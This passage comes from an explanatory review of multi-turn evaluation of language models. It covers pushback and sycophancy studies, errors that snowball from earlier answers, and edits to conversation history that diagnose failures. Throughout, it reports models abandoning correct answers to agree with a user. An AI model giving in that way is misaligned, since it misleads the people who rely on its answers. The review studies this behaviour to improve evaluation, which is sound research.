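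Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" doubled the number of changed answers and almost tripled the loss in accuracy, though it gave the model no information about the question. Part of this effect comes from high starting accuracy. GPT-4 started with 88% of its answers right. Although it changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, about 9 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and at most 3 or 4 could go from wrong to right.

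Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this into a rule. If a model is right at first with probability *a*, abandons right answers at the rate *k* and corrects wrong ones at the rate *c*, pushback changes its accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive only when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). Lee tested four small open models with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With 96 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The models in the FlipFlop experiment wrote a median of 36 words when challenged, so they may have had little opportunity to work the problem through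 again.

Lee's formula implies that challenging every answer will tend to make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose two models both correct 43% of their wrong answers and abandon 14% of their right ones. If one starts at 90% accuracy and the other at 50%, pushback on every answer takes the first down to about 82% and the second up to about 65%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 17. Real models won't have identical rates, and Qwen3-4B abandoned only 4% of its right answers on an easier test, but the gap will still tend to shrink.

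### The same objection, as a follow-up or side by side

When a model changes its answer after an objection, it may have found the argument convincing or given in to the person making it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tried to separate these explanations by presenting the same argument in two ways. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and looked for pairs of models that disagreed. In the follow-up condition, a model answered the question and then received the other model's full reasoning in the user's next message. In the side-by-side condition, it received the question and both answers in one message and had to choose the more accurate one. The model's original answer was right in about half the cases.

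| Model | Right answers abandoned, follow-up (%) | Right answers abandoned, side by side (%) | Wrong answers corrected, follow-up (%) | Wrong answers corrected, side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 13 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 22 | 46 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 26 | 81 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 43 | 92 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 36 | 47 | 55 |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o-mini, accepted the other answer more often in the follow-up, though the difference was not statistically significant for all seven. GPT-4.1 accepted a wrong argument 13% of the time when there was nobody to please, so only about 10 of the 24 points can come from how the argument was presented in the conversation. Some of those 10 points may be due to differences in the instructions between the two conditions rather than social pressure.

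Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, seem at first to have found the opposite, because their main model, Gemma 3 12B, was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see it. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice that was presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy. Its first answer was visible in half of the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the others. When the advice opposed its answer, the model changed its mind 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports something similar. Models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

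At the same time, Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, then by probability theory the model's confidence should drop to 63%, and it should keep its answer. With answers hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer had almost exactly the right effect.

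A model can show both tendencies at once, and which is stronger depends on who objects and how. Kumaran and colleagues attributed the advice to another model, while in Kim and Khashabi's follow-ups the user objected. The side-by-side condition also presented the model's first answer as one of two options to judge, which may have made the model less likely to favor it.

The timing of an objection is also easy to confuse with its content. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models had given in more often when the objection came before their answer than after it. They noticed that SycEval's milder early objections named an alternative answer, while the later ones only said that the model was wrong. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's view by 14 to 50 points. When both the early and late objections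 named an answer, the result reversed in three of five tests, with models giving in less when the objection came first. The two exceptions were both tests of Qwen3-4B. The models were small, but the reversal fits Kim and Khashabi's finding that an objection often sways a model more when it follows the model's own answer.

Models also change their answers when nobody openly disagrees with them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited for a model to answer correctly, then showed it an argument for a wrong option, introduced neutrally as reasoning that supported another choice. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97%. Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session increased the rate by 7 points on average. An examiner who supplies a plausible wrong argument is therefore testing whether the model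 can find the flaw in it. That may well be a good test of understanding, but it differs from testing whether the model can answer the question.

### Giving in, thinking again and not knowing

A model may change its answer because it has checked its work or because it is simply agreeing with the user, and counting changed answers doesn't distinguish the two. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. For every objection, the researchers also replayed the conversation without it and asked for the answer again. Only the difference between the results with and without the objection counts as its effect. This control matters because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems when there was no objection.

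When a user said they were fairly confident of the other answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recalculated, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. Sonnet showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when there was no objection and in 70 to 91% under most of the politely worded objections. The great majority of those recalculations ended with the right answer. Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. An examiner would see both models change their answers under pressure, although only Sonnet typically reworked the problem first.

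Models also differ in which kinds of pushback change their answers. On 240 moral questions, scored only on whether the verdict changed, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that named no alternative. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten models, susceptibility to a stated opinion barely predicted susceptibility to a challenge. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts in response to either. An examiner therefore can't correct for pushback by subtracting the same amount for every model.

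Models give in to pushback more often on questions they find difficult. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 6% of the time when it had been certain and 22% when it hadn't. Averaged over the models, the rate was 11 to 28 percentage points higher when a model had been uncertain, depending on the subject. Huang and Zhang found a difference of almost 40 points between moral questions on which a model was divided and those on which it was certain.

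This is a problem for the usual style of interrogation, in which the examiner looks for weak points and expresses doubt on finding one. The pushback then comes when the model is least certain and most likely to change its answer. Changing an answer when uncertain may be reasonable, and a human candidate would often do so too. A change is some evidence that the model didn't know the answer firmly, but the examiner could have found that out by asking the question several times without objecting.

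### Pressure or a lost thread?

A model that gives in to pressure is still answering the question it was asked, but one that has lost track of the conversation answers a different question, for example by forgetting a condition or keeping one that no longer applies. The examiner's last message about the tides could have caused either failure, since it expressed doubt and also left the Earth's rotation unclear.

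The most direct way to separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of the earlier conversation is to delete the doubt and keep everything else the same. If the model usually answers a complete, neutral question correctly at that point in the conversation but fails when "I doubt that" comes first, the doubt is responsible. If it fails either way but succeeds in a fresh context, the cause is the history or its length. If it also fails in a fresh context, the question may simply be too hard for it. Each version needs several runs.

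The doubt in the tides example was also justified, because the model's previous answer was wrong. A model that understood tides might have gone back to correct it, but the examiner immediately asked about the Moon. The pushback experiments described here return to the original question after the objection, so they don't measure how doubt about one answer affects the answer to a different question. Such doubt may have contributed to GPT-4o's 14-point drop in the sharding study, where the user rejected its earlier solutions before restating the whole problem.

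### Controls for difficulty and pushback

The first control is to ask every follow-up as a standalone question in a fresh context, several times and in the same words. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% on the first question to 40% on the fifth. If the model scores 90% and 50% on the same two questions in fresh contexts, the difference in difficulty accounts for 40 of the 50 points, and only the other 10 need to be explained by the history, the length or the examiner's behaviour. Guessing difficulty from reading the questions is no substitute, because a question that is hard for one model can be easy for another.

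Examiners should also fix the questions in advance where they can, so that a weak answer doesn't lead to a harder question. If the questions are standalone, examiners can also shuffle their order between repetitions. With five questions, five suitably chosen orders are enough for each question to appear once in every position. A decline from the first position to the fifth then can't come from harder questions at the end, because every position contains the same questions. Asking what tides the Sun causes before asking about an Earth without a Moon gives away most of the second answer, so an examiner has to keep such pairs in a fixed order or leave one out. If later questions must depend on earlier answers, the examiner can at least save the questions and ask them again in fresh contexts afterwards.

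Examiners should word follow-ups neutrally and not suggest an answer, unless they want to test pushback. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned 16% of their right answers when a formal request to assess some reasoning contained only the alternative answer, and 76% when the user wrote "The answer should be" followed by the same alternative, also without a reason. "Are you sure?" is milder but not neutral. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question changed 4 to 11% of answers, compared with 15 to 34% for explicit false claims.

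An examiner who does want to test pushback has to challenge both right and wrong answers, preferably chosen at random beforehand. Kim and Khashabi asked Llama 3.3 70B "Are you sure?" and suggested a different answer. The model corrected 99% of its mistakes when the suggestion was right, but it also abandoned 89% of its correct answers when the suggestion was wrong. If they had challenged only its mistakes, its tendency to agree would have looked like an excellent ability to correct itself.

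Studies also need to report the rates of corrections and new errors separately, because the two can offset each other in the total. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model went from 131 correct answers out of 200 to 132 after being asked "Are you sure?" It had corrected ten wrong answers and changed nine right answers to wrong ones.

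## How a model's early mistakes produce later ones

Developers first train a language model to continue text. In ordinary writing, the sentences after a claim usually agree with it, whether or not it is true, so a model that has written something false will plausibly continue with text that agrees with it. In an interrogation, the text the model continues includes its own earlier answers, so an early mistake can cause later ones, even on questions the model would have answered correctly in a fresh context.

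### False claims that the model could recognise

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which one mistake led to another within a single answer. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 said no and explained that 9677 is 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it isn't.

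Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third were about prime numbers, a third asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third asked whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, although most of these questions take several steps to work out. ChatGPT got 40% right and GPT-4 only 17%. When the models answered wrongly, they always justified the answer. The researchers then started a new session and asked the same model about the false claim in its justification. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The version of the paper published in 2024 added Llama 2 70B, which recognised 94%.

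Nearly all the claims being checked were false, so a model that habitually answered "no" would also have done well. Some replies, however, also supplied the correct fact. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it correctly said that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

Under the viva voce inference, a false statement is a sign of missing knowledge. Someone who read only GPT-4's first answer would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell whether 13 divides 9677. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to an answer with its first word, before it has worked anything out, and then produces whatever supports that answer. Consistent with this, when they told the two models to think step by step before answering, the errors on senators disappeared, and the error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights.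 But when each question combined three of the original ones, both models still got more than half wrong. Reasoning first can help a model avoid the initial mistake, but a mistake during the reasoning can lead to others in the same way.

### Planting errors in a running sum

An examiner is more concerned with mistakes in earlier turns. Errors also cluster when a subject is hard, so in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in earlier turns to test whether they cause later ones.

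Their task opens with a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model must add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words should be 57. The list supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the user chooses each step, so a wrong total can't come from ignorance or poor planning.

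In tests by Sinha and colleagues, all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than an even chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would be enough to produce that, since 0.955^15 is about 0.5. Sinha and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model changed its previous total, right or wrong, by the correct amount in each turn, so that old errors weren't counted again. This accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new mistakes at a growing rate.

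Either the length of the conversation or the earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong totals rose.

Larger models also became less accurate as the planted errors increased. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone hardly affected them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its input. Larger models are better at picking up patterns there, including a pattern of mistakes.

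This is a clear case of self-conditioning, because adding a number to a total is no harder when the total is wrong. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, a preregistered test, found a similar effect with a series of questions. A model whose earlier answers were wrong was more likely to get the next one wrong, especially if it was instructed to match the accuracy of its previous answers.

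The running sum is a poor guide to the size of the effect in interrogations, which rarely have 100 turns or consist of bare numbers. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts at longer tasks, such as shopping on a website or finding objects in a simulated house. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because they had to judge each failure's cause from the records.

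### Reasoning models that reject an error and still follow it

Reasoning models gave a very different result on the running sum. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the right result, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work through each turn independently. The researchers checked the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

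Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not have this effect. Gemma 3 models that reasoned in their visible replies still made more errors after a history of errors. Their earlier reasoning stayed in the history during this test because the models stopped reasoning if it was removed.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reading wrong solutions affected reasoning models, although an examiner might expect such models to have no trouble with their earlier mistakes. They tested eleven reasoning models on up to eight kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and code. Each model attempted a problem without a draft and also after reading a wrong draft solution to it. The instructions told the model to check the draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give its own solution. In another condition, the instructions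 stated repeatedly that the draft was wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 attempts per problem. The last column includes only attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
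| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 99 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 85 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80 | 65 | 77 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 49 | 40 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59 | 21 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 37 | 43 | 51 |

The most striking case is GPT-OSS-20B, which solved only 34% of the problems even when it had identified the draft as wrong, compared with 57% of the same problems without a draft. The attempts in which a model identifies the mistake are probably the easier ones, so the true effect may be larger. This selection may also explain Nemotron's apparent gain in the last column. On two of the eight tasks, however, GPT-OSS-20B did as well after rejecting a draft as without one.

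Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to examine what the models take from a draft. A player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree showing which numbers the player combines at each step. The researchers counted how many changes would turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong draft, the models produced solutions closer to it than the ones they produced without a draft, even when they knew it was wrong. They seem to have reused parts of the failed approach instead of starting again.

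The design differs from an interrogation because the drafts appeared in the user's message and often weren't the tested model's own work, since they came from the best open models on each task. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own last answer in a separate test, its accuracy also declined from one round to the next. The instruction to check the draft accounted for more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's 38-point loss on the tournament problems. After reading a wrong draft, the model solved 21% of them with the instruction and 42% without it. An examiner seldom gives such an instruction, so the remaining 16-point loss is probably the better estimate for this model.

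### Giving the same wrong answer again

The history in *Contextual Drag* contained a worked solution, whereas Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted only a wrong answer. They asked a multiple-choice question, inserted the wrong answer as the model's reply, repeated this exchange several times and then asked the question again. They tested seven small open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one.

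After two planted answers, 45% to 87% of the wrong answers matched the planted option, depending on the model. After five, the range was 65% to 94%, and after ten, the share was above 75% for every model. Each question had three wrong options and the researchers planted one at random, so a model that ignored the history would have matched it in about a third of its wrong answers. Most of the models' wrong choices therefore came from the conversation, although the lowest share after two planted answers, 45%, is not far above chance.

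Planted errors also lowered accuracy. Over six tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 65% without planted errors, 59% after one and 49% after five. The loss varied widely by test. After five planted errors, Qwen3-4B fell from 97% to 95% on school science questions and from 41% to 15% on GPQA Diamond. This suggests that a wrong answer does more harm where the model is unsure, though Nam and colleagues found that a model's initial performance on a particular GPQA question only weakly predicted its performance after the errors.

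Larger commercial models were affected too. On 43 problems about shapes, with two planted errors, accuracy fell from 46% to 17% for GPT-4.1, from 65% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planted error was usually the model's own most common mistake on that problem. Few examiners ask exactly the same question three times, and a model might take the repetition as a request for the same reply. The experiment most resembles an interrogation in which the examiner returns to a point the model has already got wrong.

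### Why thinking helps with some errors and not with others

Qwen3 with thinking lost accuracy after wrong drafts but not after wrong totals, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results. The experiments differ in other ways.

| Experiment | What the history contains | How the error bears on the new question | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Wrong totals | It contains no idea the model could reuse | Qwen3 unaffected |
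| Wrong drafts | A full written solution | Same problem | Most lost accuracy, the strongest very little |
| Repeated answers | A wrong answer | Same question | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points on shapes |
| Sharded tasks | The model's own attempts | Same problem with new details | o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than other models |

One difference is task difficulty. Each step of the running sum is easy, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that good models sometimes got wrong. A model that can easily work out the right answer has less need to rely on a wrong one in its history. This fits the small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all the tournament problems unaided.

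Conversations also differ in how much earlier reasoning stays in the history. Cheng and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from their drafts, as ordinary chat software does, but the written solution still set out the failed approach. A wrong total contains no approach for the model to reuse. The results from Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that a wrong answer alone can lead to later mistakes, although the researchers limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens, so it may have had little room to work the problem out again.

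The relevance of the earlier error to the new question probably matters most. In the running-sum task, the history shows only that the model has been making mistakes, and thinking seems to stop the model from imitating them. A wrong draft, however, contains an idea about the problem the model has to solve. Thinking doesn't necessarily help there, because the model adopts the idea while it thinks. The results don't establish this interpretation, because none of these experiments varied difficulty, earlier reasoning and relevance separately.

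If this is right, reasoning models are least protected from their earlier mistakes when examiners question them. Follow-up questions are about the explanation the model has already given, which remains in the conversation history in full sentences. A mistake in that explanation is relevant to almost everything the examiner asks next.

Models carry correct answers forward too. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's last answer in a conversation resembled the one before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about as strong in successful conversations as in failed ones. They also collected failed conversations about problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90% of these failures to earlier answers. Reading transcripts is an unreliable way to identify causes,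 but this result agrees with the experiments with planted errors.

### One wrong premise, four wrong answers

In the tides interrogation, the model got four of five answers at least partly wrong. The first mistake was its claim that the Earth's spin causes the far-side bulge, and the other three wrong answers only repeated that claim or drew conclusions from it. The answer about high tide coming fifty minutes later each day was the only one that didn't depend on the claim, and it was correct.

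Probability theory gives a way to count such answers properly. The examiner multiplies the initial odds that the model is reciting by one factor for each answer:

P(answer | earlier answers, reciting) / P(answer | earlier answers, understanding)

The words "earlier answers" matter because even a model that understands tides may well repeat a mistake that is already in the history. At the failure rates assumed earlier (80% if reciting, 10% if understanding), the first mistake is 8 times as likely if the model is reciting. In the table, which uses invented figures, the reciting model then repeats the mistake 90% of the time and the model that understands repeats it 75% of the time.

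| Answer | If reciting (%) | If understanding (%) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin causes the far-side bulge (wrong) | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| The same claim again (wrong) | 90 | 75 | 1.2 |
| High tide fifty minutes later (right) | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |
| No rotation, no far-side bulge (wrong) | 90 | 75 | 1.2 |
| No Moon, no tides (wrong) | 90 | 75 | 1.2 |

The product is about 3.1, so an examiner who began undecided should be 75% sure that the model is reciting. An examiner who treats the four mistakes as independent uses a factor of 8 for each, gets a product of about 910, and ends up 99.9% sure. With the dependence included, the three later mistakes together multiply the odds by only 1.7, while the one correct answer divides them by 4.5.

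Treating answers from the same interrogation as independent can also distort a whole study. Fifty interrogations of five questions each produce 250 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 250 separate conversations would. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per interrogation and *r* is the correlation between answers in the same interrogation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 250 answers contain about as much information as 83 independent ones. The correction applies to correct answers as well as mistakes, since five correct answers may all follow from one good opening statement.

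An examiner can reduce the problem by including questions that don't depend on the same claim. For tides, the examiner could ask why high tides are higher at full and new moon, when the Sun and Moon pull along the same line. The answer doesn't involve the spin, so a mistake on that question would be largely new evidence.

It also helps to test the premise itself in a fresh context, as Zhang and colleagues did with their models' false claims. The examiner could ask whether the ocean would still bulge on the side away from the Moon if the Earth did not rotate and, in another conversation, whether the Earth's spin causes that bulge. The correct answers are yes and no, so a model that always says no can't get both right. If the model answers both correctly, it could recognise its claim as false, as GPT-4 could with 13 and 9677. If it repeats the claim in both, it probably has a real misconception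 about tides, but the four wrong answers are still evidence of only one misconception.

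## Replacing earlier answers to see whether they caused the failure

Asking a failed question again in a fresh context removes the model's earlier answers, the examiner's earlier messages and the length of the conversation all at once. If the model then answers correctly, something about the conversation caused the failure, but the examiner doesn't know what. To narrow this down, the examiner can replace one or more of the model's earlier answers in the transcript, leave the questions unchanged, and ask the last one again. If the model now succeeds consistently, its earlier answers probably contributed to the failure.

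Replacing earlier answers is an examiner's main diagnostic tool because it changes a suspected cause and shows the effect, which rereading the transcript can't do. Most chat apps don't let users edit the model's replies, so the examiner usually needs the developer API.

### Four ways to edit a history

| Edit | What it keeps | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, such as "Acknowledged", for every earlier answer | The examiner's messages and the number of turns | Removes correct statements along with mistakes, and shortens the history |
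| A one-sentence summary of every earlier answer | The examiner's messages and the gist of the answers | Removes detail and shortens the history, but may preserve a mistake |
| A correct answer in place of a wrong one | The examiner's messages and a complete conversation | May give away part of the next answer, and brings in another writer's style and length |
| A placeholder for a single answer | The examiner's messages and everything before that answer | Later answers may refer to missing text, unless the model writes them again |

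In the tides interrogation, the suspected cause is the claim that the Earth's spin produces the far-side bulge. Placeholders remove that claim, but they also remove the correct account of the near-side bulge. If the model still fails, the claim may have been harmless, or the model may have needed the correct part. A summary of the first answer might read "The Moon's gravity raises one bulge and the Earth's spin raises the other", which keeps the mistake. Summaries are better for testing whether the wording or length of the earlier answers caused the failure. Replacing the first answer with a correct one removes the claim, but if the new answer mentions that the Sun also raises tides, it answers the fifth question too.

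Replacing only the first answer leaves the mistake in the history, because the model repeated it in its second answer and relied on it in its fourth. If the model writes those answers again, the conversation can develop without the original mistake, but each new answer could also change the result by chance.

### Blanking out every earlier answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested placeholders on the sharded tasks of Laban and colleagues. They used 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five models scored lower when the instruction arrived over several turns:

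| Model | Loss from full to sharded instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Grok scored highest on full instructions, but Luna's score dropped least in conversation, so the model that does best on single questions isn't necessarily the most robust over multiple turns.

Li and colleagues then took the finished sharded conversations, replaced every answer except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Sharding had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, so the placeholders recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

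This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Function calls (commands for other software) gained 0.223, while Python code lost 0.133. DeepSeek lost 0.149, and the other four models gained about 0.07 on average. Earlier answers evidently hurt in some conversations and helped in others, and a placeholder removes both effects. Li and colleagues don't explain why code got worse. Perhaps a partly working program is worth keeping, whereas a function call is short enough to write again from the user's messages.

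On the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, the placeholders corrected 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) and turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. These percentages make the edit look more beneficial than it was, because there were far fewer failures than successes before the edit. If the edit had done nothing and chance alone had changed 249 answers in each direction, it would still have seemed to correct 42% of failures while causing only 19% of successes to fail. The net gain of 108 correct answers, or 5.6 percentage points, is a fairer measure.

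Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since it wouldn't produce better results for function calls and worse ones for code. But Li and colleagues report no replays of unedited conversations, which would have shown how many answers change without an edit. An examiner should include them. If the model fails in nine of ten unedited replays and succeeds in nine of ten edited ones, the edit caused the improvement. If it already succeeds in five of ten unedited replays, the original failure was largely bad luck.

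The placeholders also shortened the history, which might have helped by itself. But longer placeholders gave almost the same result in a test described in the next section.

### Finding the answer that did the damage

Li and colleagues replaced one answer at a time to find out which ones mattered. They changed the chosen answer to "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and replayed the user's remaining messages while the model wrote new answers. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, trying about six replacements in each.

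In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, and in two thirds of those, more than one did. Among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% contained at least one replacement that turned failure into success. Averaged over the conversations, however, 57.6% of replacements left the score unchanged, while 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

The way the conversations were selected makes these figures look better than they would in general. A conversation that ended in a wrong answer can't get worse, so on right-or-wrong tasks a replacement could only help or do nothing. Making several attempts also raises the odds that one succeeds by chance. If each new run had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, six runs would produce at least one success 47% of the time, close to the 48.4% observed.

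A repeat test suggests that luck wasn't the main explanation. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the replacement helped, did harm or changed nothing. A success that occurs in only one run in ten would almost never recur in both repeats. But in the other 17 conversations, the runs disagreed even at temperature zero.

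Repeating the same edit also can't show that the *content* of the removed answer caused the failure. At temperature zero, a model may produce much the same output each time it receives the same text, and almost any change of wording might have changed that output. Rewording the answer without changing its meaning provides a useful comparison. If rewording corrects the later answer as often as removal does, the content did not cause the failure.

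An answer's position is a poor guide to whether it caused the failure. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the effect of replacing an answer was almost unrelated to how far the answer was from the end of the conversation. In Qwen3-14B, the attention an answer received (a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input) also did not distinguish answers whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing.

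A better guide is whether an earlier mistake concerns the new question. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when they were asked alone. They varied the preceding turn so that it contained correct but unrelated information, an unrelated mistake or a mistake about the subject of the question. Factual accuracy was highest after the correct information, lower after the unrelated mistake and lowest after the mistake about the subject. This supports the suggestion in the previous section that relevance matters most when earlier errors cause later ones, though only for one model. The examiner should start by replacing the earliest answer that contains a false claim relevant to the failed question.

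### What real conversations need from the earlier answers

Sharded tasks suit placeholders because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In real conversations, however, users often refer to what the model has written. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered the users' messages with the full history and with reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

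The table counts the models whose answers got better, showed no statistically significant change, or got only slightly worse when the full history was replaced with a reduced one.

| What remained of the history | Comparable quality | Comparable focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
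| User's messages and placeholders | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models therefore often did as well without the full text of earlier replies, but most needed at least the gist. The table understates the harm a model's own replies can do, because these histories contained replies from the chatbots in the original conversations rather than the model's own. When Huang and colleagues filled the history with each model's own replies, two of the three small models did better when placeholders replaced them. These models' replies may have been worse than those of the commercial chatbots.

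Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the users' later messages by how much they depended on the conversation. It classed 36.4% as new, self-contained requests, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% as referring back without concrete feedback, as in "Reflect on your response." On the self-contained requests, models did about as well with placeholders as with the real earlier replies, even the two models that otherwise did worse with placeholders. An examiner who asks standalone questions should therefore expect the earlier answers to make little difference on average, so a large difference on a particular question is worth investigating.

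One of the conversations shows how easily an examiner could misread such a case. A user asked why it helps that RMSProp, a method of training neural networks, divides each adjustment by a running measure of how large recent ones have been. The user then asked whether the division would slow the network down when it was still far from the right solution. With the full history, the model replied with eight general benefits of the division, only two of which were relevant to the new question. With a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier reply, it wrote a third as much and addressed the new question. The first reply looks like recitation, but the second suggests that the model could do more than recite, and that the long explanation in its history had drawn it back to the old question.

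However, a summary doesn't reproduce the effect of the full conversation. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations and GPT-5.5 judge the answers. For satisfying the request, the answers averaged 3.80 out of 4 with the full conversation, 3.78 with the last message and a summary of up to 160 words, and 3.31 with the last message alone. But 30.8% of the answers written from a summary differed from the full-history answer in a way that could change what the user did, such as by recommending something else, compared with 44.7% of those written without any history.

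Because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, some of that 30.8% may be ordinary variation between attempts at the same request. The model that wrote the summaries never saw the last message, so it couldn't select the facts that would answer it. This precaution is well worth copying, because an examiner who summarises a transcript after watching the model fail may select those facts without noticing.

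### When the history flatters the model

An examiner can also make the opposite error of crediting a model for an answer that came from the conversation history. This risk is greatest when the replacement answers are correct, because they may contain facts needed for the next answer or serve as examples of a good one.

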